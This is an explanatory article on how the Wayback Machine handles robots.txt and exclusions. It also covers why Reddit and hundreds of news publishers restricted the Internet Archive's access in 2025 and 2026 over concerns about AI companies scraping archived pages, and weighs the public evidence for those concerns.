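# Wayback Machine access restrictions by publishers and platforms over AI scraping

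## How the Wayback Machine works and how it treated robots.txt before 2025

The Wayback Machine lets anyone view saved copies of web pages by date. The Internet Archive, a US nonprofit library founded in 1996, runs it. Journalists, lawyers, historians and librarians use it to find pages that have changed or vanished. The collection holds more than one trillion copies, according to Briefly's *News publishers limit Internet Archive access due to AI scraping concerns*, a repost of reporting from early 2026.

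Since August 2025, the discussion platform Reddit and hundreds of news sites have limited or blocked the Archive's access to their pages, citing concerns about artificial intelligence. Publishers say that AI companies, which need large amounts of text to build their models, take, or could take, articles from the Archive's copies without visiting the publishers' sites, a practice known as proxy scraping. The Archive replies in its *FAQ publishers blocking the Wayback Machine* (2026) that it built the service for human readers and watches for abusive access.

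The dispute is partly technical, since "blocking the Wayback Machine" can mean several measures with quite different effects, and partly historical. For more than fifteen years, the Internet Archive let almost any site owner hide all of a site's archived pages with a two-line robots.txt file. In 2017 it proposed ending this practice, but what happened next is less clear than most accounts suggest.

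### Crawling, storing and playing back

Web archiving starts with a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and downloads them. The crawler follows links from page to page, so it tends to find well-connected sites and miss pages that nothing links to. It does not log in or type queries into search boxes. It identifies itself to each site with a name called a user agent. The Archive's crawler currently uses the name archive.org_bot, according to Archive-It, the Archive's subscription service for libraries and other institutions that build their own web collections. Anyone can also save a single page by hand with the Save Page Now feature.

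For much of its history, the Archive depended on a crawler run by Alexa Internet, a web-traffic company that Brewster Kahle co-founded just before he founded the Archive. The crawler was named ia_archiver, and Alexa donated what it collected. Amazon bought Alexa in 1999 and closed it in 2022. The Intercept (2023) reported that the Archive received more than three petabytes of data from Alexa between 1996 and the end of 2020. The two crawler names, ia_archiver and archive.org_bot, have caused confusion ever since.

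The Archive stores each page its crawler captures as a snapshot, with the time of capture in the snapshot's address as a string of digits. In an example from the Archive's help page, *Using the Wayback Machine*, 20000229123340 stands for 29 February 2000 at 12:33:40. The Archive also keeps the response code that the site's server returned. A calendar shows successful captures as blue dots and visits that returned a client error, the family of codes that includes refusals, as orange dots.

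In the last step, playback, a reader enters an address and picks a date, and the Wayback Machine rebuilds the page from stored files. If a linked page has no snapshot for that date, the reader gets the nearest one available, or sometimes the live page if the Archive never captured it. According to the help page, the delay between crawl and playback is three to ten hours. In 2006 it was a week to six months. A news article can therefore become readable in the Wayback Machine on the day it is published, if a crawler reaches it.

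Software can also query the Archive's holdings through an API, an interface for requesting data in bulk or in structured form, without displaying pages to anyone.

### Where a site can be kept out

A site can be kept out at each of these steps. At the crawl, a site owner can publish a robots.txt file asking named crawlers to stay out of some or all of its pages, but compliance is voluntary. The owner can also set up a hard block, in which the site's servers recognise the crawler by its user agent or network addresses and refuse to send it pages, whether or not the crawler follows robots.txt. At playback, the Archive can hide a site's stored snapshots from the public, which is called a playback exclusion. It can also exclude a site from its API while leaving the pages open to human readers.

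| Restriction | Who applies it | Future snapshots | Existing snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Site owner, as a request | Prevents them if the crawler complies | No effect under the standard; under the Archive's own policy from the early 2000s, hidden as well |
| Hard block | The site's servers | Prevents captures by the blocked crawler | No effect |
| Playback exclusion | The Archive, usually at the owner's request | Hidden if the exclusion covers their dates; the owner can also ask for crawling to stop | Hidden from the public |
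| API exclusion | The Archive | Still captured and viewable, but closed to API requests | Still viewable, but closed to API requests |

A hard block is stronger than a robots.txt file, but it leaves every earlier snapshot public. A block aimed at archive.org_bot also may not catch pages that outside contributors give to the Archive, as Alexa did for years.

Robert Hahn, head of business affairs at The Guardian, worried most about the Archive's API, because AI companies want structured databases. He considered the Wayback Machine's ordinary pages "less risky", in remarks excerpted in Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*. The Archive can act on his worry about the API and still preserve pages. It already limits the rate of bulk downloads and prevents them for certain sites, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking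 the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*.

### What two lines of robots.txt can do

Suppose a newspaper puts this file at the top level of its site:

```
User-agent: archive.org_bot
Disallow: /
```

The Dutch engineer Martijn Koster devised the format in 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, later adopted a formal version, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022). Under that standard, a crawler first fetches the robots.txt file and looks for a group of rules under its own name, which archive.org_bot finds here. It then compares the address of each page it is going to request with the paths in those rules. Every path on the site begins with a slash, so "Disallow: /" covers everything except robots.txt itself, and the crawler should not download any pages.

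All other crawlers may continue, because the file has no group for "*", the symbol that stands for every crawler without a group of its own. A newspaper that published only these two lines would be asking the Internet Archive, but no AI company, to stay away.

The crawler's name in the first line, archive.org_bot, contains a dot, but the standard allows only letters, hyphens and underscores. A strict parser could discard the line as invalid and then ignore the "Disallow" beneath it, since a rule outside any group does not apply. This probably does not matter much in practice, because Archive-It includes the dot in its own sample files.

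The larger weakness is that robots.txt cannot enforce its rules. Koster and colleagues wrote that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and advised anyone who needs real control to use a security measure such as a password. A crawler can ignore the file or never read it. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) measured how often bots comply. When a rule closes a whole site, a compliant bot should request only the robots.txt file, so the study calculated compliance with that rule as the share of a bot's requests that went to the file. Compliance fell as the rules became stricter, from a request to slow down to a complete ban. Crawlers for search-engine optimisation complied most, with AI assistants and AI search crawlers close behind, which surprised the researchers. Operators' public promises were a poor predictor of compliance. PerplexityBot complied fairly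 well although its operator had disclaimed any duty to, while BrightEdge promised compliance and showed little.

That result concerns bots that identify themselves. Such figures would not link a crawler using a false name to the company behind it. Deck (2026) reports in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* that some AI companies, including Perplexity, have used undeclared crawlers to get around robots.txt.

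Even if every crawler complied with robots.txt, the newspaper could not use it to express what many publishers might want, which is "preserve this but do not train on it". The format's two instructions, allow and disallow, cover only fetching, not what happens to a page afterwards. The newspaper could allow archive.org_bot and disallow AI crawlers by name, and those that complied would stay off its site. But a company that wants the same article from the Wayback Machine requests it from the Archive's servers and has no reason to read the newspaper's robots.txt file. So an owner who fears proxy scraping and has only robots.txt to work with can reduce the risk only by asking the Archive not to take the snapshot.

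An IETF working group is trying to fill this gap by drafting a vocabulary for preferences about AI use. The blogger astral100 gives an example of how such a preference might look in robots.txt, with the line "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" below a rule that allows access. In the August 2026 draft of *AI Preference Vocabulary*, Keller and Thomson (2026) warned that the contents did not reflect a consensus of the group. A companion draft on how to attach preferences to content had lapsed by the middle of the year, according to the listing in the IETF's *AI Preferences*. Even a finished version would only state a preference, which a scraper could ignore just as it can ignore "Disallow".

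### The Oakland Archive Policy

The Archive opened its collection to the public in 2001 and soon received requests to remove material. In *exclusions from the Wayback Machine*, a representative signing as Jeff (2002) explained that September that the Archive might remove pages without notice if an author or publisher objected, either through a robots exclusion or by contacting it. He added that the Archive had removed some materials after lawyers for the Church of Scientology claimed ownership of them. Several critics of the church replied that the material was their own. One of them, Andreas Heldal-Lund, complained that the Wayback Machine listed his site as removed at his own request.

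Three months later, on 13 and 14 December 2002, an informal group of people interested in digital archiving met at the University of California, Berkeley. Their advisers included representatives of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and of Berkeley's law school. The meeting produced the Archive Policy Special Interest Group's *Recommendations for Managing Removal Requests And Preserving Archival Integrity* (2002), known as the Oakland Archive Policy.

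The policy sorts requests by who makes them and why. For copyright complaints from third parties, archivists should check the claim, comply if it appears valid, and try to make the request public. They should generally refuse requests based on objections to the material's political or religious content. When a government asks for removal, they should comply with applicable court orders. Owners of private websites can have their material removed much more easily, through a "self-service" robots.txt route that requires no reason and involves no publicity.

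In that route, the file served as evidence of ownership, because only someone in control of a site can normally add a file there, and as an instruction to the crawler to stay away in future. The policy's sample file had the same two lines as the newspaper's above, with ia_archiver as the name. Adding the file also removed every document from that domain from the Wayback Machine, including those saved years before. Eric Hellman, who heard Kahle speak at a library conference in June 2003, noted in *internet archive* (Hellman, 2003) that the Archive honoured exclusions "retroactively". An owner who closed off one folder would lose the old snapshots of that folder too.

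The robots.txt standard covers only fetching, so retroactive hiding was the Archive's own choice. The Archive also used this policy in its dealings with lawmakers. A review of Section 108, the part of US copyright law that covers libraries, asked whether a new exception for web preservation should leave out commercial sites such as news media. Michele Kimpton of the Archive answered no in *Written Response to Section 4, Section 108* (2006), because any owner could already block capture. She reported that the policy had worked since 2001 for over 50 million sites, and that most owners who understood the purpose wanted to stay visible. The Berkeley meeting took place a year after the date she gave, so its participants probably wrote down a practice that the Archive already followed.

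The weakness of this approach was that it let a domain's current owner block access to everything earlier owners had published there. When an owner stops paying to renew a domain name, a speculator can buy it and put up a parked page, a placeholder that carries advertising or an offer to sell the domain. Parked pages often come with a robots.txt file that blocks crawlers. The Wayback Machine applied that new file to the domain's whole history, so a site built by a defunct company or a dead hobbyist could disappear from public view because of someone with no connection to it. The Oakland policy did provide for changes of ownership, but only case by case, so someone first had to notice the problem and complain.

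### The 2017 post and the objection to it

Mark Graham, director of the Wayback Machine, wrote in April 2017 in the Archive's *Robots.txt meant for search engines don't work well for web archives* that people complained "almost daily". His other reason was completeness. Site owners write robots.txt mostly for search engines, to keep duplicate pages and large files out of search results. An archive needs those pages and files to save a page as visitors saw it.

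Graham's announcement was limited. A few months earlier the Archive had stopped consulting robots.txt on US government and military sites, for both crawling and display, and this had caused no problems. "We are now looking to do this more broadly," he wrote, but he gave no date or list of sites and did not say that the policy for everyone else had changed. Site owners could still e-mail the Archive, and Graham repeated in the comments that they could ask it to remove stored pages as well as stop crawling.

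Later accounts described this as a decision already made. Within days, TeleRead's *The Internet Archive will soon stop honoring robots.txt files* (2017) restated the intention as a forecast. A research guide from the Boston College Law Library describes a decision to stop relying on the standard. The Intercept wrote in 2023 that the update had extended the practice to all sites.

Ed Summers, a software developer who works with archives, criticized the post on his blog, inkdroid. He distinguished the Archive's two uses of robots.txt, deciding what to crawl and deciding what to show, and argued against dropping both. He saw the file as an imperfect part of a conversation between publishers and archives, valuable because anyone could read it. If the Archive ignored it, he predicted an "arms race" in which site owners who wanted to stay out would block the crawler by network address or name,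 using server rules that outsiders couldn't see. He also pointed out that many people who publish on the web are not powerful institutions, and that a standard suited to governments may be too harsh for them.

Both sides had a point, but they were partly discussing different uses of robots.txt. The parked-domain problem came entirely from the second use, retroactively hiding archived pages. Several commenters on Graham's post recognized this and proposed a narrower change, in which the Wayback Machine would obey the robots.txt file in force on the day of each crawl and not apply later files to earlier captures. This would have restored access to the lost sites and kept the public opt-out that Summers valued, but it would not have addressed Graham's complaint about missing images and duplicate pages, which does concern crawling.

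Summers's forecast of less visible blocks has since come true at some large publishers. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* notes that The New York Times hard-blocks the Archive's crawlers. But the newspaper cites access by AI companies as its reason, and it also names archive.org_bot in its robots.txt file, so this is weak evidence that the Archive's policy led to the hard block.

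### What the Archive did afterwards

The clearest evidence that the old system remained in use after the 2017 post is a dispute over the journalist Joy Ann Reid's former blog. In December 2017 her lawyers asked the Archive to take down snapshots of the blog, saying that someone had inserted fraudulent posts. Archive staff found no sign of tampering with the snapshots and declined, partly because the material was journalistic. Then a robots.txt file aimed at the Wayback Machine appeared on the live blog, in February 2018 according to Vice's *Joy Reid and the weaponization of internet archives*. The Wayback Machine processed the file automatically and hid the snapshots. The Internet Archive acknowledged in its account of the dispute that the staff who had refused the lawyers were unaware of this.

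So ten months after Graham's post, a robots.txt file on a private site still hid old snapshots and blocked new ones. Rhizome's *Web Archives' Photoshop Moment* described this as the Archive's current policy in April 2018, and the digital-preservation blog dshr (2018) gave the same description that December.

There is less evidence for the years after 2018. The Archive's help page still lists robots.txt as a reason a site "may have been excluded from the Wayback Machine", and advises owners who want their sites included to make sure the file does not block crawlers. This page may not reflect current practice, since parts of it are plainly old, including a recommendation to install the toolbar of Alexa Internet, which closed in 2022. Archive-It obeys robots.txt by default but lets subscribers override it for a particular site, and one of its two crawling tools also ignores exclusions on images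 and style files unless configured otherwise. Known Agents' *What is archive.org_bot?*, an entry in an outside company's database of bots, lists the crawler as expected to comply with robots.txt.

None of these documents shows that the Wayback Machine fully switched to ignoring robots.txt. The exception for government and military sites is firmly established, but the evidence suggests that crawlers continued to obey robots.txt on other sites. It is less clear whether a new robots.txt file still hides old snapshots as automatically as it did in Reid's case.

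In 2015 the Archive was still telling site owners to use robots.txt to remove their pages. Its current page, *How do I request to remove something from archive.org?*, directs them to email the addresses, the period they want excluded and the period during which they controlled the site. Staff then review the request, with no guarantee of the outcome. An undated form hosted on Jotform, *Wayback Machine Exclusion Request*, defines control as holding the domain name, the web-hosting account or the relevant social media account during the period in question. Under that definition, the buyer of a lapsed domain has no claim over snapshots from before the purchase.

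## Reddit's block of August 2025 and the evidence of scraping through the archive

By 2024, Reddit was selling AI companies access to the discussions in its more than 100,000 communities. In a letter in Reddit's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), a draft prospectus for its stock-market listing, chief executive Steve Huffman named data licensing, advertising and commerce as ways for the business to grow. He expected Reddit's data to remain "a key element in the training of future LLMs", the large language models behind chatbots.

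404 Media reported in *Reddit* that the filing put the contracts already signed at $203 million or more over two to three years, which is very roughly $70 million to $100 million a year. Reuters reported that Google alone would pay $60 million a year. The $203 million does not include OpenAI's licence, because OpenAI signed a few months later.

From around 25 June 2024, Reddit's robots.txt file disallowed all crawlers from the whole site, according to software developer Willison's *Google is the only search engine that works on Reddit now* (2024). Read literally, this included the Internet Archive, but Reddit promised that "good faith actors" such as researchers and the Archive would keep their access. Cyprus Mail's *Reddit to update web standard to block automated website scraping* (2024) adds that this access had to be for non-commercial use.

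The exception for the Archive was therefore not in the robots.txt file that Willison saw. He noticed that Reddit seemed to send a different version to one of Google's testing tools, so Reddit may have been showing different rules to different crawlers. Outsiders could no longer tell from the public file which crawlers Reddit allowed, which is close to what Ed Summers had warned about in 2017.

### The change and Reddit's reasons

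The promise lasted a little over a year. On 11 August 2025 The Verge reported that Reddit would let the Wayback Machine crawl only its homepage. The crawler would not have access to posts, comments, profiles or subreddit pages, according to Engadget's *Reddit is restricting its availability to the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*. Reddit said the limits would start "ramping up" that day and that it had told the Archive in advance.

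In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Reddit Is Blocking the Wayback Machine From Archiving Posts*, Reddit said it had learned of instances in which AI companies broke platform policies, including its own, by scraping data from the Wayback Machine. It said it would limit the Archive's access until the Archive could "defend their site and comply with platform policies", for example by deleting content that had been removed from Reddit, to respect user privacy.

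Replying for the Archive, Mark Graham did not dispute the claim. He told PC Gamer, in *The internet is about to get a little worse*, that the Archive had a "longstanding relationship with Reddit" and that discussions were continuing. The talks had not restored access by February 2026, when Graham's Techdirt article *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) still listed Reddit among the organisations limiting or blocking the Archive. Reddit has since gone further in closing off its data, and in August 2026 it was planning to retire its public API, according to *Old Reddit could be the next casualty of Reddit's war on AI* (Bell, 2026).

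The demand about deleted posts is hard to meet. Companies that license Reddit's data must use what court papers call a Compliance API, which notifies them when a user deletes a post or comment, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot*. The Archive could in principle act on the same notices. But one snapshot of a Reddit thread may hold comments by hundreds of people, so to honour a single deletion the Archive would have to alter the saved page or hide the whole thread. Much of the Wayback Machine's purpose is also to keep pages that have since changed or vanished. Reddit's users still have a legitimate interest in deletion, even without AI scraping, since someone who deletes a post about an illness or a divorce probably wants it gone everywhere.

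### What a homepage-only record loses

Snapshots of Reddit's homepage, a list of popular posts, record little more than which headlines and posts were popular on a given day, according to The Verge's Jay Peters, quoted in *Reddit will block the Internet Archive* (Willison, 2025). The Archive can no longer save the pages that contain the discussions.

In his letter to investors, Huffman listed among Reddit's contributions the worldnews subreddit's coverage of the war in Ukraine and the part the wallstreetbets subreddit played for small investors in 2021. If something similar happened now, the Wayback Machine could save the titles of posts that reached the homepage, but not the comments below them, and nothing from a small subreddit whose posts never reached it. If a comment's author deleted it, a researcher would have no saved copy to check a quotation against.

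The reports describe a limit on crawling and don't mention a block on viewing existing snapshots. Unless the Archive added one, an AI company could still have collected years of old Reddit threads from the Wayback Machine on 12 August. Deleted posts that were already in a snapshot would also have remained visible.

### What Reddit has disclosed

Reddit's only public evidence that AI companies were scraping its posts through the Archive was a statement referring to "instances" of it. Reddit did not name the companies, give dates or volumes, or specify whether they wanted the posts to train models or to answer users' questions. Gizmodo wrote that Reddit had discovered the scraping, while Engadget wrote only that Reddit "seems to believe" it was happening and that it was unclear what had changed since 2024.

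Reddit's lawsuits are another possible source of evidence. In June 2025, two months before the block, Reddit sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, in a California state court over bots that allegedly visited Reddit's own site more than 100,000 times. Its claims include breach of its user agreement and trespass on its servers. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back in March 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). Some sentences in her order sound like findings against Anthropic, but they rest on Reddit's allegations, and the order settles only which court hears the case.

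A second suit is much closer to the dispute with the Archive because it concerns scraping through a third party. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), filed in New York that October, accuses three data-scraping businesses, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, of taking Reddit posts from Google's search results. Reddit compared the scrapers to bank robbers who cannot get into the vault and so attack the armoured truck. The complaint also accuses Perplexity, which runs an AI "answer engine", of using posts scraped from Google's results.

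In this case, Reddit did give details. It subpoenaed Google and published how many results pages containing Reddit data each scraper had opened automatically between 1 and 13 July 2025, about 3.1 billion in total. Reddit also wrote a test post that only Google's crawler could reach. It alleges that Perplexity's answer engine was returning the post's contents within hours.

If Reddit closed every other route, the text of the test post must have passed through Google, although the test doesn't show who took it from there. Reddit could set a similar trap for the Wayback Machine by letting only the Archive's crawler see a post and then questioning chatbots about it. In the complaint, Reddit describes no such test and accuses no one of scraping the Archive, though it filed the complaint ten weeks after announcing the block. It mentions the Wayback Machine only once, in a footnote that cites a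 2021 snapshot of AWMProxy's website as evidence of what that company used to advertise.

This omission is only weak evidence against Reddit's claim. The suit relies mainly on a US law against circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and Google has such measures on its results pages. Wayback Machine pages are open to anyone, so copying them would be hard to bring under that law, and Reddit's lawyers had good reason to leave them out. Reddit may also have server records or a tip from a partner that it prefers to keep private, but nobody outside the company can check evidence it hasn't released. News publishers later restricted the Archive with a similar lack of public evidence.

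A federal judge largely declined to dismiss the New York suit at the end of July 2026, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. The ruling did not settle the facts, because at that stage a court asks whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true. Another judge dismissed a similar suit by Google against SerpApi that month but allowed Google to refile. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, objects to Reddit's whole theory because users hold the copyright in their posts and SerpApi was scraping Google, not Reddit.

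### Two older signs that AI developers used the Archive

Two better pieces of evidence that AI developers have used the Archive date from 2023, though neither is about Reddit. The Washington Post analysed C4, a collection of web text that Google compiled to train language models, and ranked the websites in it by how much text came from each. The Wayback Machine's domain, web.archive.org, came 187th out of millions.

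So text from archived copies did end up in a major training set, but nobody needed to target the Archive or get around a publisher's block to put it there. Google made C4 by filtering a 2019 crawl by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes copies of much of the web for anyone to use. Common Crawl's crawler had followed links into the Wayback Machine as it would on any other site. The ranking counts everything under the Archive's domain, whichever site a page originally came from, so it gives no figure for Reddit.

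The other sign is an outage in May 2023, when tens of thousands of requests per second from machines rented in Amazon's cloud took down the Archive's website. Brewster Kahle wrote afterwards that the requests were for the text files of public-domain works. The Archive blocked the machines, then had to block a second group doing the same thing. Graham later attributed the overload to an AI company. The episode shows that at least one AI company scraped the Archive heavily, but it was after scanned works, which are a different collection from the saved web pages.

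### Whether the Wayback Machine is worth scraping

*New age of internet censorship* reports comments from some Reddit users who doubted Reddit's story. They argued that an AI company would be unlikely to scrape the Archive because it would be difficult and slow. The Wayback Machine does often load slowly, and the Archive limits bulk downloads.

The Wayback Machine is a poor source for an answer engine, which needs today's posts. It shows a page some hours after the crawl at best, and a crawler must first happen to visit the right thread. Google's results are far better for this purpose, and Reddit says Perplexity got its material from them. The delay matters less to a company training a model, because a discussion from 2015 will be about as useful to it next month as it is now.

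Rate limits are also a weak protection, because a scraper can spread its requests across many network addresses. If the Archive allowed each address one page per second, a scraper with a single address would collect about 31 million pages in a year. That is slow compared with the billions of posts and comments on Reddit, even with many comments to a page. With 1,000 addresses, it would collect 86 million pages in a day. Addresses are easy to rent, and Reddit cites a claim by AWMProxy to have had more than 350,000. The Archive can notice such traffic and block it, as it did in May 2023, but in that incident the requests resumed from new machines.

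The objection therefore weakens the idea that the Wayback Machine served as a live feed of Reddit, but it is much weaker against the idea that somebody copied old threads for training. Scraping old threads through the archive was feasible, and Reddit's claim is plausible, but the public evidence does not establish that it is true.

In *Reddit Will Block the Internet Archive*, Tsai asked why the Archive doesn't repeat the crawling policy of the original site, and called the alternative "a Napster for data laundering", after the file-sharing service. A reader replied that one robots.txt file would have to hold the rules of every archived website, and that the Archive cannot know about blocks a site enforces on its own servers. Another suggested covering only the major sites, or closing the archived pages to all crawlers. Such rules could keep out crawlers that obey robots.txt, and might have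 kept a good deal of archived text out of C4, but they would not stop a scraper that disguises itself.

### Licence income

Many people suspected that Reddit was simply protecting its revenue. PC Gamer argued that Reddit's motive was money, since it was willing to let AI companies train on its posts once they had paid.

In its New York complaint, Reddit lists lost licensing fees among its injuries and argues that unpunished scraping would encourage its paying customers to scrape too. Advertising still brings in most of its revenue, which reached $805 million in the second quarter of 2026, but investors also care about the licences. Reddit's shares fell 21 per cent in a day after it announced those results without any new data deal, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

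Reddit's financial motive doesn't make its scraping claim false, since a company that sells access to its data has more reason than most to look for leaks and more to lose from them. Its concern for privacy may also be sincere, because it uses the same licences to get AI companies to respect deletions. When a company copies the data without a licence, Reddit loses both the fee and that control.

The form of the block fits the commercial motive somewhat better. Reddit's selling point to AI companies is that its data "constantly grows and regenerates", in Huffman's words, and limiting crawling keeps new conversation out of the Archive. The block also benefits people who delete posts written after August 2025, but not those whose older posts the Archive had already saved.

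## How news publishers restricted the archive in 2025 and 2026

Several large news publishers restricted the Archive within months of Reddit doing so, in quite different ways. Andrew Deck and Hanaa' Tameez first reported the restrictions in January 2026 for Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism based at Harvard University. Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), a newsletter sent that week, summed up the publishers' fear with the quoted phrase "backdoor threat to our content".

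### The New York Times, The Guardian and USA Today Co.

The New York Times told Nieman Lab that it was "hard blocking" the Archive's crawlers. At the end of 2025 it also disallowed archive.org_bot in its robots.txt file, which adds little to a hard block but is publicly visible. In a statement reprinted by Techdirt, a spokesperson complained that the Wayback Machine provides "unfettered access to Times content" without authorization, including to AI companies. Taken literally, the complaint covers everyone who reads the Times there without permission, not just AI companies.

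The Times had also tried to keep the Archive out in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, by disallowing ia_archiver, Alexa Internet's crawler. Alexa had stopped contributing to the Archive in 2020, so the rule probably kept nothing out of the Wayback Machine. The Times declined to tell The Intercept why it had added the rule. The Intercept also found that some Times articles were missing from the Wayback Machine, apparently because the paper had emailed requests to exclude them.

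Snapshots had embarrassed the Times by exposing stealth edits, which are changes made to an article without a note to readers. In 2016 the paper revised an article about Bernie Sanders so heavily that its tone went from praise to scepticism, and a blogger used the Wayback Machine to show the changes. Nothing connects that episode to the 2021 rule, so hiding stealth edits is only a possible motive.

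The Guardian took much milder steps, which it arranged with the Archive. It withdrew from the Archive's API and had its article pages filtered out of the Wayback Machine, but its regional homepages, topic pages and other landing pages stayed visible. It acted after finding in its access logs that the Archive crawled its site frequently. Those logs don't record AI companies' visits to the Archive. The Guardian said it had not documented any scraping through the Wayback Machine and was acting as a precaution.

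The Guardian's Robert Hahn told Nieman Lab that the Archive "tends to be good citizens" and blamed "the law of unintended consequences".

The Guardian's measures take effect on the Archive's side, so the Archive could later lift them and make any articles it had kept saving visible again. If the Times lifted its hard block in 2030, the Archive could save its pages as they stood then, but not as they looked on the day of publication. Some coverage missed this difference. For instance, Macquarie University's *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI crawling* lists The Guardian among publishers that confirmed they were ending the Archive's access to their pages.

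USA Today Co. (formerly Gannett), the largest newspaper publisher in the United States, disallowed two crawler names, archive.org_bot and ia_archiver-web.archive.org, across its papers in 2025. A spokesperson said the reason was "safeguarding our intellectual property". At least one of its papers, the Des Moines Register, is also under a playback exclusion. Looking up the paper's address in the Wayback Machine returns a message that it "has been excluded", and readers can't view old snapshots or any new ones.

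### Paywalls, licences and policies against all bots

The Financial Times blocks every bot that tries to scrape its paywalled pages, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and the Archive, according to the Nieman Lab passage in Pixel Envy. Most of its stories are paywalled, so usually only the free ones reach the Wayback Machine. The Financial Times would have reason to block the Archive even if AI companies did not exist, because anyone could read archived copies of its paywalled articles for free.

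The Atlantic has a blanket policy against scraping, according to Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026). The magazine's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, called the Wayback Machine "an amazing resource" in a video that the Internet Archive quotes, but he worried that its contents would reach both the big AI companies and everyone building "some kind of subsidiary AI". A magazine can negotiate with or sue a few large companies, but hardly every small developer. Freiberger's *Why 340+ News Outlets Are Blocking History* quotes Thompson making a more commercial argument, that with unrestricted archiving "you lose bargaining power" when negotiating licences.

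The Baltimore Banner's chief technology officer told Nieman Lab that if ChatGPT found a Banner story in the Wayback Machine, the paper could not be sure "how well it would be attributed back to us". This concern is about chatbots that look up pages to answer questions, and has little to do with training. A chatbot that cites the archived copy sends readers to the Archive instead of the Banner. Blocking the Archive fixes this only if the chatbot can then find the story on the Banner's own site.

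The French newspaper Le Monde has the strictest general policy of these publishers. Since 2023 it has moved to blocking almost all non-human traffic unless the operator has a licensing deal, as OpenAI, Meta and Perplexity do, according to Digiday's *Le Monde blocked the bots*. Paul Laleu, its chief technology officer, cited Common Crawl as one reason for blocking even bots that don't present themselves as AI crawlers. He said it is very hard to know what a crawler's operator will do with the content "behind your back". By that reasoning, the Archive's good intentions are not enough, because the publisher also has to trust everyone who might copy from the Archive.

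Publishers have resisted Common Crawl in much the same way. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported that the News/Media Alliance, a trade body, wrote to Common Crawl in April 2026 on behalf of 20 publishers who had opted out of its collection, including CNN, NBC and USA Today. Of the 241 sites that Nieman Lab found disallowing an Archive crawler in January, 240 also disallowed Common Crawl, according to *AI Scraping Concerns Put the Web Archive at Risk*, a summary by the student blogger L4N14KE4. Most of the 241 sites belong to USA Today Co., so the overlap mostly reflects one company's choice rather than a general policy among publishers.

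Money also matters. Hackaday points out that news outlets are generally happy to let ProQuest and LexisNexis, which sell access to databases of articles, index their work. Those companies sign contracts that give publishers a fee and a say in what happens to their articles, while the Archive offers neither. Meredith Broussard, a data journalist at New York University, told Nieman Lab that thinner profit margins have made publishers more protective of their intellectual property. She called the dispute "the latest skirmish in a very old battle", with AI companies as the catalyst.

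Publishers with these motives may also sincerely fear AI scraping. A publisher that hopes to sell its back catalogue to AI companies has good reason to worry that they will get it for free.

### Whether AI companies took articles from the Archive

In its January statement, the Times said only that AI companies had access to its articles through the Wayback Machine. By the spring, Times spokesperson Graham James was making the stronger claim that the newspaper's content on the Archive "is being used by AI companies in violation of copyright law", according to The Next Web. He named no company and gave no dates or amounts in the remarks quoted there.

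Deck and Tameez (2026) wrote in Nieman Lab's *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* on 20 May that no news publisher had confirmed to them that an AI company had already scraped its content from the Wayback Machine. In an interview excerpted by the Internet Archive, Deck added that many publishers had acted "preemptively" and that none could point to a particular AI company.

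Both statements can be true, because "used" covers more than scraping. Google's C4 dataset includes text from the Wayback Machine. If some of that text came from the Times, companies that trained on C4 used archived Times articles without scraping the Archive themselves. The Times may also be holding back evidence for its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, one of several such cases listed in Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*. But James's claim comes from a party to that lawsuit, and whether such use violates copyright law is disputed. James named no company or dataset, so the claim is plausible but unproven.

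Publishers argue for acting before they have proof, because articles are hard to get back once copied into a training set. J. Emory Parker, a data editor at the health publication Stat, disliked the blocks but called them "rational" in a post that Nieman Lab quoted. He argued that AI scraping breaks the "loose social contract" that made projects like the Archive possible.

### Nieman Lab's two counts

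Nieman Lab also published figures on how far the blocking has spread. For the January count, Deck and Tameez used journalist Ben Welsh's database of robots.txt files from 1,167 news websites. The Archive had not answered their questions about which crawlers it ran, so they used four crawler names that Dark Visitors, an outside service that tracks bots, associated with it. They found that 241 sites in nine countries disallowed at least one of the four.

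Nieman Lab put USA Today Co.'s share of those 241 sites at 87 per cent in January and "about 80%" in May. The January figure fits the other numbers better, and the May figure is probably a loose rounding. The company's papers made up 18 per cent of Welsh's database, or about 210 sites, and Techdirt quotes Nieman Lab as saying that all of them disallowed the same two names. About 210 sites is 87 per cent of 241, while 80 per cent would be 193.

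In the January count, very few publishers in the sample other than USA Today Co. had used robots.txt against the Archive. Excluding that company's sites, about 31 of the roughly 957 sites left in the database, or 3 per cent, had done so.

By May, Deck and Tameez had found another 141 sites, for a total of 382 in ten countries. Of these, 342 were local outlets, and 93 per cent of the total were in the United States. Many belonged to McClatchy, Advance Local, USA Today Co., Tribune Publishing or MediaNews Group, which are five of the country's seven largest local newspaper publishers. The hedge fund Alden Global Capital owns Tribune Publishing and MediaNews Group. In July 2025 Alden ran an editorial in more than 60 of its daily papers demanding that AI companies ask permission and pay for news content, and both chains are suing OpenAI and Microsoft alongside the Times.

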